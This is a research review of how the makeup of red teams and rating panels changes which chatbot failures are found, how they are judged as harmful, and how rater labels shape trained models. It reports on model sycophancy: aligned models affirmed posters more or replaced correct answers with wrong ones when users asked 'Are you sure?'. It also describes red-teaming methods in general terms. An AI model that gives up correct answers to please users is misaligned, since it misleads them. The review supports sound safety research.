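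## How does the membership of a red team change what it finds and what it counts as harm?

There is better evidence that membership changes what a red team counts as harm than that it changes how much harm the team finds. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found that raters who belonged to the group under attack were more likely than others to say that a chatbot had broken its rule on hate speech, but that testers from that group did not provoke significantly more failures. Testers' backgrounds probably affect which failures they look for, but the evidence comes mainly from interviews and from studies without a comparison group. New instructions or a new definition of success can also change the results, even when the people stay the same.

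### Finding a failure and judging it

A developer hears of a failure only if a tester provokes it and whoever judges the output then counts it as harmful:

chance of a report = chance that someone finds it × chance that the judges count it

A red team finds a failure if any one of its members does. Suppose most testers each have a 2% chance of finding a particular failure, but someone who has been stalked has a 20% chance because they know what to look for. A team of five ordinary testers would find it about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). Replacing one of them with someone who has been stalked would raise that to about 26% (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.8).

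Suppose a mixed red team has a 26% chance of finding a failure, and five judges then vote on whether the output is harmful. If one judge has been stalked and would call it harmful with probability 0.7, while the other four would each do so with probability 0.3, a majority calls it harmful 27% of the time. The developer then hears of the failure only 7% of the time (0.26 × 0.27). If all five judges had been stalked, a majority would call it harmful 84% of the time, and the developer would hear of the failure 22% of the time with the same testers. Mixing the testers therefore achieves much less if the judges mostly share one view.

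*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, 2026) notes a growing emphasis on how testers' backgrounds shape the risks they uncover. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes two ways to vary a red team's membership, by handpicking experts from different fields or by recruiting a crowd from the public. Earlier research on crowdsourcing suggests that combining the two could offset some of the weaknesses of each, but the right balance is unclear.

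### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest early accounts of who was on a red team. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the US, nearly all through MTurk, and published 38,961 of their attempts to make its models misbehave. About two thirds of the testers had a degree, compared with a third of the US population. About 50 of the testers made roughly 80% of the attempts.

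The testers chose their own topics, and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their tolerance for upsetting material. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At the end of each conversation, the testers scored their own success from 0 to 4.

Each tester therefore did both jobs. A tester who often gave themselves a 4 may have been good at provoking harmful answers, or may just have been easily shocked. The researchers also used a model to score how harmless the answers were, but they had trained it on the testers' choices between answers, so it wasn't an independent check on the testers' idea of harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite the study as an example of high disagreement between raters about whether attacks succeeded, so a different set of judges could well have judged different attacks successful.

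Ganguli and colleagues collected their data anonymously, so they could not test whether demographics affected the type or success of the attacks. A small, well-educated part of the public did most of the testing, and the study does not show what other people would have found.

### Assigning the targets

STAR, a procedure from Google DeepMind, gives testers much less freedom and separates finding from judging. It has four steps:

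1. A program writes instructions for each conversation. They name a rule for the chatbot to break, how hard to push, and a type of use, such as looking for information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also name a target group by race, gender or both. The tester chooses the topic.
2. The tester talks to the chatbot and decides when to stop.
3. Two raters judge whether the chatbot broke the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely didn't", and write down their reasons. Raters from the target group judge conversations about that group, medical professionals judge medical ones, and fact-checkers judge those about public discourse.
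4. If the two ratings are at least two points apart, an arbitrator reads the conversation and both raters' reasons, then gives a rating and reasons of their own. The same matching rules apply to arbitrators. All three ratings stay in the record.

In January 2024, 225 testers in the US produced 8,360 conversations this way, and 286 people judged the conversations. Testing took 1,614 hours and judging took 1,622, so a developer who budgets only for testing would leave out about half the labour.

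The instructions appear to have strongly affected what the testers covered. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several sources into 20 themes. Three themes, concerning racism, gender bias and hatred of demographic groups, made up 51% of the STAR sample, 15% of the sample from Anthropic's red team, and 7% of the sample from a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. STAR's testers had explicit instructions to work on these subjects, but the people, models and dates also differed, so membership may explain some of the gap.

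All three red teams mostly missed problems with advice and recommendations. This theme covered 30% of the conversations that ordinary users had flagged in a real chatbot, but at most 1.3% of any red team's sample. This suggests that people who try to break a chatbot run into different problems from its ordinary users. It doesn't mean that the red teams missed 30% of harms, because users can also flag answers that are merely unhelpful.

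### Did belonging to the target group matter?

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether results differ when testers and judges belong to the group an attack targets. They gave half of the attacks on each group to testers from that group and half to other testers, and had people outside the group judge some of the conversations. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference.

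| What the researchers compared | Matched | Unmatched | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 40–41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.33–0.37 |
| Testers who got it to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Testers who got it to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The size of the overall gap between matched and unmatched raters is uncertain. Matched raters said the chatbot had broken one of the two rules in 45% of cases. For unmatched raters, Weidinger and colleagues give 30% in their text but 38% or 39% in their tables. The tables are also inconsistent, since they give 40–41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, which can't average as low as 39%. If the figures for the separate rules are right, the overall gap is about four points, not the 15 implied by the text.

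The two kinds of rater also objected to different things. Matched raters more often objected to indirect references to the group and to "positive" stereotypes. Unmatched raters seemed more likely to object when the user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to challenge it. They were also more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they did not flag the chatbot. Lowering the threshold for unmatched raters would therefore not have made them flag the same conversations as matched raters.

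The gap is hard to attribute to matching alone. Only 17% of these conversations had both matched and unmatched raters, so most of the comparison is between different conversations. Raters may also differ in how harsh they are overall. Suppose White raters flag 40% of conversations and everyone else flags 50%, whichever group is the target. If the attacks are spread evenly over four ethnic groups, a quarter of the matched ratings come from White raters, and the matched rate is 47.5%. If half of the unmatched ratings come from White raters, the unmatched rate is 45%. Matching would then appear to add 2.5 percentage points even though it had no effect. Comparing each rater's verdicts on attacks against their own group with the same rater's verdicts on attacks against other groups would remove this problem.

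The instructions may have contributed too. STAR's example instructions tell matched raters that people from a group are the best judges of harm to it, and ask them to rate from that group's perspective. Such instructions could make any rater more alert to offence. Weidinger and colleagues do not say what instructions the unmatched raters were given.

Matching made no clear difference to how many successes testers had, and the two measures pointed in opposite directions. But the success rate doesn't show whether insiders and outsiders found the same failures. If each group provoked ten failures, all 20 could be different. The result is a reason not to expect more successes from matched testers, but a developer might still want them for the kinds of failure they find.

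STAR's result for raters is the reverse of the overall pattern in *ModelCitizens*, where outsiders judged posts more harshly than insiders did.

### What an arbitrator settles

The arbitrator steps in only when two raters disagree widely. If one says that the chatbot "definitely" broke the rule and the other says that it "probably didn't", they are two points apart and the arbitrator decides. If one says "probably" and the other "probably didn't", the arbitrator never sees the case, because they are only one point apart even though their verdicts are opposite.

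Agreement between STAR's raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The raters' written reasons help explain their disagreements. Some thought a fictional story containing stereotypes "promoted" those stereotypes, while others thought it only described them. Some blamed the user for tricking the chatbot. Clearer rules could settle many of these disputes.

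Arbitrators mostly agreed with part of each rater's argument and then gave their own view. They have more information than a tiebreaker who sees only two scores. But they read the raters' arguments before giving their own rating, so they may be swayed more by how well an argument is written than by how sound it is. Weidinger and colleagues judged the reasoning to be of high quality, but did not report sending the same disputes to a second arbitrator, which would show whether the verdicts were repeatable.

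### Testing for a prejudice against oneself

In South Korea, graduates of universities outside Seoul are stereotyped as less able, and their universities are referred to by a derogatory word, *jibangdae*. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express the stereotype.

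The participants used their experience both to design tests and to judge the answers. They knew that the prejudice tends to surface in areas such as hiring, dating and private tutoring, and they based their tests on situations they had lived through, heard about or feared. When an answer made them uneasy in a familiar way, they asked more questions. They objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by themselves, which an outsider might well have taken for practical advice.

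Many participants, however, made themselves mark an answer as safe because it was based on statistics, even though it hurt to read. One participant called such an answer factual but said its finality left her feeling helpless.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. We can't tell whether they were better at finding failures than outsiders, because no outsiders attempted the task and the participants judged their own success. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), which could be because they provoked more harmful answers or because they counted more answers as harmful.

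The researchers measured the participants' state before and after the task. They report the size of each change as Cohen's d:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

Distress, rated from 0 to 100, rose with d = 1.08. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of participants ended the task more distressed than they began it. Negative feelings rose by almost as much (d = 1.00), and participants became more conscious of stigma (d = 0.71). They also thought less well of their group (d = 0.47), but this result could easily have occurred by chance, because its p-value was 0.049 and the researchers tested several outcomes. Participants' self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

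Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Several felt both proud of a successful attempt and hurt by the answer it produced.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from reading attacks on one's own group. Forty-five minutes of any offensive content, or of any difficult and frustrating task, might have had some of the same effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need outsiders who test for the same stereotype and insiders who test for an unrelated one. Kim and colleagues also excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, so a developer who didn't screen people might cause more harm. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so we don't know how long the effects lasted.

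Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, mostly enjoyed the work and reported no significant negative emotions. They could avoid any subject that upset them, which the Korean participants could not do without leaving the study. A developer has to weigh this protection against coverage of harms, because the people who know a harm best may have the most reason to avoid the subject.

### Whose findings count inside an organisation?

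Members of a red team may have no influence over what their organisation treats as harm. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose jobs involved red teaming or closely related work. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that they should let the blue team win. Another said furious managers ordered his team to stop after it exposed a serious flaw in weather prediction software.

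Some organisations decide what counts as harm before the testers start. One team of four checked a social media bot against a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert on a government project worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Adding people with varied experience to such a team would probably change little, because the team would have no way to record a harm that isn't on the list.

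A team can also be mixed in age and gender while its members all have similar knowledge. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests, and become less creative. Outside experts have blind spots too. The psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot were used to giving questionnaires in person, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a machine asked the same questions.

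Staffing decisions can unintentionally change a panel's judgements. One of the two women interviewed said that men on her team had complained about the effects of reviewing AI-generated pornography or had left, and that managers had gradually given all of this work to women. Women gave somewhat higher harm scores than men in DIVE, so a change like this could make verdicts on sexual content harsher without any change to the written policy.

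These interviews show how an organisation can silence or narrow a red team, but not how often this happens or how many failures go unreported as a result.

### The same tester with a different brief

Red teams usually differ in their instructions as well as their members. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found 13 ways in which they vary. For example, instructions range from a single line to hundreds of words, and only some define harm or give examples of it.

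They then ran simulations in which the tester was always the same language model and only the brief changed. They rewrote five real briefs, including those from the Anthropic and Korean studies, into 45 versions and used each against five target models. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included examples and 14.4% when it did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the brief defined harm and 18.7% when it did not.

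These gaps are weak evidence about the effect of examples and definitions, because there were only five original briefs, and the ones with examples or definitions differed from the rest in other ways too. The evidence about the type of harm named in the brief is stronger, since the researchers varied it systematically. The type of harm the tester was told to look for mattered nearly as much as which model it was testing. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. A typical change in the target model multiplied them by 1.31, which would raise it to about 21%.

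Language models may respond to wording differently from people, so these effects may differ in size in human teams. But the possibility of such effects makes simple comparisons between teams unreliable. If the Korean participants succeeded more often than Anthropic's crowdworkers, the reason could be their experience, their brief or their 20 minutes of training.

### The same outputs with a different cutoff

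Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and they often don't say how they decided. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two chatbots. The share of answers counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the chatbot. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 answers (89%), but a human annotator had marked only 9 of these as successful attacks. The evaluators disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator had marked as successful attacks.

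The cutoff for counting an answer as a success can change the success rate even when the people and outputs stay the same. One evaluator scored answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% when a 5 was required. In the Korean study, participants could not decide whether 14 of their 82 attempts had succeeded. Their success rate can be calculated as 63% if these count as failures, 76% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as successes.

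Evaluators may also disagree because some judge whether the chatbot did what the user asked, while others judge whether its answer could cause harm. If a chatbot explains how to get into a teenager's phone but the method doesn't work, the attack counts as a success by the first standard but probably not by the second. Two raters with the same views about privacy could therefore give opposite verdicts.

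How much the panel's membership matters also depends on the question raters are asked. Almost anyone can tell whether a chatbot refused, but a rater may need to know the subject to judge whether its answer could do damage. Wan and colleagues give the example of an annotator who can program, and so can tell whether code would work, but might find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Their human labels came from one person, so they treat those labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

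### Alone or in a team?

Testers often work alone. According to *Reality Check* (2025), red teaming often takes the form of a challenge in which individuals look for weaknesses. The testers in the Anthropic, STAR and Korean studies also held their conversations individually. But several of the company testers Ren and colleagues interviewed worked in teams that met to plan tests and divide up the work. One said his whole team had taken up a technique he suggested.

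Sharing ideas in this way could widen or narrow what a team finds. If ten people each pick one of ten areas at random, they cover about 6.5 areas on average, because some choose the same one:

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5

A red team that divides ten areas between its members covers them all, while one whose members all copy the first successful idea may cover only one area, though it might report more successes there. Ten people who never meet can also cover all ten areas if someone assigns them, as STAR's program does. So a team may outperform a crowd of individuals because it divides the work, without any benefit from discussion.

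None of these studies isolates the effect of working in a team rather than alone. Feffer and colleagues note that exercises vary in whether people work at the same time, but they kept this fixed in their simulations. Comparing company teams with crowdworkers would not isolate the effect either, because the two groups also differ in their knowledge of the model, their time and their managers.

A fair test would randomly assign similar people to work alone or together, with the same brief and the same number of hours. Separate judges, who didn't know which condition an output came from, would then decide what counted as a failure. They would count each distinct failure only once, because a team that shares its discoveries can produce the same one many times.

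## Does the makeup of the panel carry through to the trained model?

The makeup of a panel affects the trained model, though the effect was small in the most direct experiment. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Choices about how to combine and use the ratings made a bigger difference. A varied panel also has little effect if its members are comparing very similar answers.

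### From votes to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe as widely used for training reward models, links two answers' reward scores to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

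Take the parent who wants to get into a teenager's phone. Suppose strict raters prefer the cautious answer, which declines, to the direct answer, which explains a method, 90% of the time. Lenient raters prefer the cautious answer only 20% of the time. If strict raters supply 60% of the labels, the pooled preference for the cautious answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

When 62% of the pooled labels favour the cautious answer, the reward model fits them best by scoring that answer ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49, higher than the direct one. If strict raters supply only 30% of the labels, the pooled preference for the cautious answer falls to 41% and the difference becomes −0.36. The developer then trains the chatbot towards the direct answer, even though each rater's preferences are unchanged.

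The sign changes when the strict raters' share passes about 43%. Near that point, a small change in recruitment, such as going from 45% strict raters to 40%, can reverse what the chatbot learns. If lenient raters preferred the cautious answer 60% of the time, the makeup of the panel would affect only the size of the difference, not its sign.

A single reward difference also does not show how divided the raters are. With strict raters alone, the cautious answer would be ahead by 2.20, and with lenient raters alone, it would be behind by 1.39. The pooled difference of 0.49 is the same as if every rater chose the cautious answer 62% of the time.

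Taking a majority vote before training hides the division further, because it exaggerates the larger side's lead. With five raters per pair from the 60% strict pool, the reward difference nearly doubles, from 0.49 to 0.93.

### Do reward models recognise a divided panel?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They called a pair contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 other pairs from the same dataset.

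One of these models predicted a score for each answer after training on HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers had combined across raters. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers.

| How raters had judged the pair | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
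| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The model's gap between the two answers was slightly smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones, but it did not treat contested pairs like ties. The gap was wider when raters held strong opposing preferences than on contested pairs in general. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs.

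Training a reward model on every rater's label instead of a combined one should in principle help, because closer votes imply a smaller difference in reward. But it did not solve the problem, because a reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people will be divided, and the standard models did this poorly.

The researchers had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, so that an answer some people love and others hate gets a wide spread. This model was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A developer could use such a model to find divisive answers without knowing which group any rater belongs to.

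Most of the disagreements were not about safety. In samples the researchers read closely, differences over length played a part in 38% of contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Whether the chatbot should have refused was an issue in only 5% and 4%. The results are therefore better evidence about preference labels in general than about judgements of harm.

### Training on women's labels or men's

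Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied whose ratings they used to train models, then measured the models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

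A model without safety training wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time.

Men's odds of calling an answer toxic were 18% lower than women's, which Ali and colleagues describe as "18% less toxic". If women called 40% of answers toxic, that would imply about 35% for men. Conservatives found the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. Black and White participants hardly differed on toxicity, whereas in DIVE, Black raters gave images clearly higher harm scores.

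The researchers then trained separate copies of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer was emotionally aware.

| Panels compared | What GPT-4o-mini judged | Difference between the trained models |
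|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity score | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Share of emotionally aware answers | 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Share of emotionally aware answers | 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each seemed to affect only the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

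Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, so this measure of agreement within the panels would not have predicted the difference between the women's and men's models.

A difference in harshness alone probably doesn't explain the result either, because DPO learns only which of two answers raters scored better. Women and men may therefore have ranked some answers differently, although random variation in the ratings could also have produced different preference pairs.

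The results were consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. This consistency shows that the differences don't depend on one model, but not that another sample of women and men would produce them. Training on two random halves of the women's ratings would show how much difference to expect by chance. Chance is a bigger concern for the comparison by ethnicity, because the study had only 138 Black participants, whose 690 ratings could cover at most 39% of the answers.

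The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores toxicity and emotional awareness. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to the judgements of White liberals, models trained on feedback from White or liberal raters will score higher even if other people don't find them more aware. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Black or conservative raters would agree. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of panel changed the models, but weaker evidence that any panel made them better.

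### Panel effects and procedure effects

Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, the aggregation rule and the training method, so readers can compare the size of the panel effect with the effects of these other choices.

| Choice | Options compared | Gap in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Aggregation rule | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 0.084 |
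| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores several answers to the same prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. The researchers compared it with DPO on data that combined toxicity and emotional awareness. Training with DPO on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

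The gap between aggregation rules is partly due to how much data each rule keeps. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings to learn from, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Using only answers on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but that rule would have kept only about 260 answers.

Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per answer. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158, so averaging seems to keep useful information that voting discards. Majority voting did little better than using one rater's score, which lowered toxicity by 0.146. This isn't surprising, since three raters choosing from five options can easily all disagree, and the researchers broke ties at random.

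The test of rating scales has a similar weakness. The researchers created the two-point ratings afterwards by merging the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which also left less data. People who had to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" might have judged differently.

The panel effect won't always be the smallest. Women and men differed only modestly in their ratings, and comparing the strictest and most lenient raters could produce a much larger gap. But if a developer changes the panel and the aggregation rule together, the effect of the rule could easily hide the effect of the panel.

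### Does a group's own data serve it best?

A model trained on one group's labels may not be the best model for that group. Ali and colleagues did not ask women and men which trained models they preferred. An older study of content moderation tested a related question with classifiers, which predict people's judgements rather than write answers.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people about pairs of similar comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The 1,500 pairs had divided earlier raters, and at least ten people judged each pair.

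People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment than people with a bachelor's degree. Men and women hardly differed.

Classifiers trained on different groups' answers also behaved differently. But a classifier trained on a group's own answers usually predicted that group's judgements no better than classifiers trained on other groups' answers. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever training data the researchers used, perhaps because their members gave more similar answers.

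Lerner and colleagues trained one classifier per group and gave each classifier equal weight. This approach predicted the judgements of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier in which every annotator counted equally. They suggest that equal weights may help by reducing the influence of groups that supplied more labels.

In the phone example, weighting the two groups equally would make the pooled preference for the cautious answer (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 55%, however many strict and lenient raters the developer recruited. The cautious answer would win even if strict raters supplied only 30% of the labels. But if a group is small, a few unusual members can have a lot of influence.

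### When the answers are all alike

Raters can express a difference in values only if the answers they compare differ on those values. If a chatbot offers two refusals to the worried parent, lenient raters can pick the politer one, but the developer won't learn that they wanted an answer that gave a method.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, suggests that this problem is common. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with answers from 21 language models. They used traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values, the same two contrasts behind the cultural zones in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis.

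People within every country preferred widely different values, so even a panel from a single country would include opposing views. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

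The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They took prompts from PRISM, whose original answers came from 21 models, and had a GPT-4o judge choose the answer in each pair that better fitted a given value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices, using several methods. The judge acted like a panel whose members always voted for the same value, so its influence on the trained models should have been easy to see.

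The effect was barely visible when the same judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The trained models won only about half the time, close to chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" to each prompt and repeated the experiment. The trained models now won around 70–90% of comparisons.

Asking one model for varied answers provided enough variety, while collecting answers from many models did not. Even a perfectly single-minded judge could hardly change a model with the original PRISM answers, so real raters who shared a preference for traditional values would probably have had little effect either, because they would have voted less consistently. PRISM's broad recruitment therefore cannot by itself ensure that a model learns how the raters differ.

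A language model judge produced the labels, and its choices matched the researchers' own labels on 78–86% of test pairs. The researchers argue that its errors matter less because they used the same judge throughout and changed only the answers. But the experiment doesn't show how much a mixed panel of people improves a model once the answers differ.

### One adapter for each group

A developer can avoid averaging the preferences of opposed groups by training a separate version of the model for each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* for 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They trained a separate adapter for each group, a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model answers.

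The researchers started with answers from Pew opinion surveys. A language model turned the survey questions into messages a user might send and wrote replies in favor of each option. For each group, the preferred reply supported the group's most common survey answer, and the rejected reply supported another option. On questions that divided Democrats and Republicans, the preferred and rejected positions were often reversed between the two parties.

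They trained the adapters with DPO, which makes this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p⁺ / p⁺₀) − log(p⁻ / p⁻₀)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the adapted model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, p⁺₀ and p⁻₀ are the original model's probabilities, and σ is the logistic function. The number β controls how far the model can move from the original, and the researchers set it to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two models are identical. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

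The same formula shows what can go wrong if a developer pools opposed groups. The quantity inside σ corresponds to the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Its best value is 0.49 for the pool that prefers the cautious answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the expression in brackets must therefore reach 4.9, which raises the odds of the cautious answer over the direct one by a factor of e^4.9, or about 134.

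A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would then choose the cautious one more than 99% of the time, although 38% of the labels favoured the direct one. Real training may stop well short of this point, but it can make a chatbot almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of labels favoured. Separate adapters would give strict and lenient raters each a model that usually gives the answer they prefer.

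The adapters learned their own groups' views. On test questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models matched a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After training, models matched their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other groups' answers 28.0% of the time. If training had only shifted the models towards generally popular opinions, both figures should have risen.

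The groups being compared benefited unequally even though they had equal amounts of data. Across four base models, agreement with the most common Democratic answer rose from about 40% to 53%, while agreement with the most common Republican answer rose from about 35% to 42%, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. Zhao and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may be further from the original model's, or less consistent.

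Separate adapters also hide disagreement within each group. An answer that 51% of Republicans chose would count as the Republican position just as much as one that 95% chose. This is a serious limitation if raters' judgements of harm vary mostly within demographic groups, as they did in the datasets Saakyan and colleagues analysed.

### Sycophancy after group alignment

Zhao and colleagues also measured an unintended change in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Three of their seven measures were based on the models' replies to 200 Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong. The other four tested whether a model gave worse answers to factual questions when the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one.

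Models aligned with Democrats were more sycophantic than models aligned with Republicans on one measure and less sycophantic on another. On a five-point scale for how strongly a reply affirmed the author of a post, the Democratic models averaged 2.93 and the Republican models 2.66. But when a user asked "Are you sure?", the Democratic models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on about 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican models.

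A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The researchers found that the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was twice the simple average. Differences between groups exceeded what chance would explain on three of the seven measures, and the pattern was strongest for affirmation.

A model can affirm a poster more strongly without flattering them. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. A model aligned with Democrats sided with him against his employer, while one aligned with Republicans emphasised workplace rules. Both responses may reflect views in the training data rather than flattery. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't treat changes in affirmation as good or bad in themselves.

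The training method also affected the side effects. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model only on the preferred replies, made the models blunter for every group, by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale of indirectness. DPO used the same labels but changed the models' tone much less. A developer whose model became blunter after training on a new panel's labels might wrongly blame the panel.

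The researchers trained each adapter only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They suggest comparing the demographic groups with randomly formed groups to show how much of each change comes from a group's views and how much from training a model on any narrow set of opinions.

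## Who should sit on a panel, and can language models take their place?

Who should sit on a panel depends on how the developer will use the panel's judgements. Raters who apply the developer's standards need training and should agree with each other. Raters who supply evidence need relevant knowledge or experience, and raters who decide on the public's behalf have to represent it fairly. Language models may be able to apply a written standard or check facts, but they don't yet reliably reproduce how different groups of people judge harmful content.

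### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne calls the three roles extension, evidence and authority. They differ most clearly in what a developer should do when it disagrees with a rater.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong. A hiring test like InstructGPT's, which rewards agreement with the designers, suits this role. Coyne would expect such a panel to resemble AI designers demographically, and he thinks complaints about its lack of diversity are misplaced.

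If labels are treated as evidence, each one gives the developer a reason to change its mind about some fact. If the fact is the correct dose of a medication, the panel needs expertise. If it is whether an answer would hurt someone, the panel needs people with a wide range of experience, because those in the affected position often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Groups don't have to be represented in proportion to their numbers unless the developer is trying to learn what the community thinks.

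If a panel has authority, its labels give the developer a reason to act even if the developer remains unconvinced. Like a small legislature, the panel can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne adds that even a representative panel probably has this authority only if the developer consents.

Suppose 100 people consider the answer that tells a parent how to get into a teenager's phone, and 62 of them think the chatbot should have declined. If they are applying a policy that allows help for parents, the 62 have misapplied it and need better training. If they are evidence of public opinion, the developer should record 62% rather than report that "the public objects". If the question is whether the method would also work for a stalker, one phone technician may know more than the other 99 people. And if the panel has the authority to decide, the chatbot declines,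 even if the designers think this is a mistake.

Raters can learn their role from the wording of the question. Coyne's examples include asking raters in the extension role "Which best fits company policy?", those in the evidence role whether most people would find an output offensive, and those in the authority role whether the system should be able to produce it. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harmless they should use. Coyne suggests that instructions like this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

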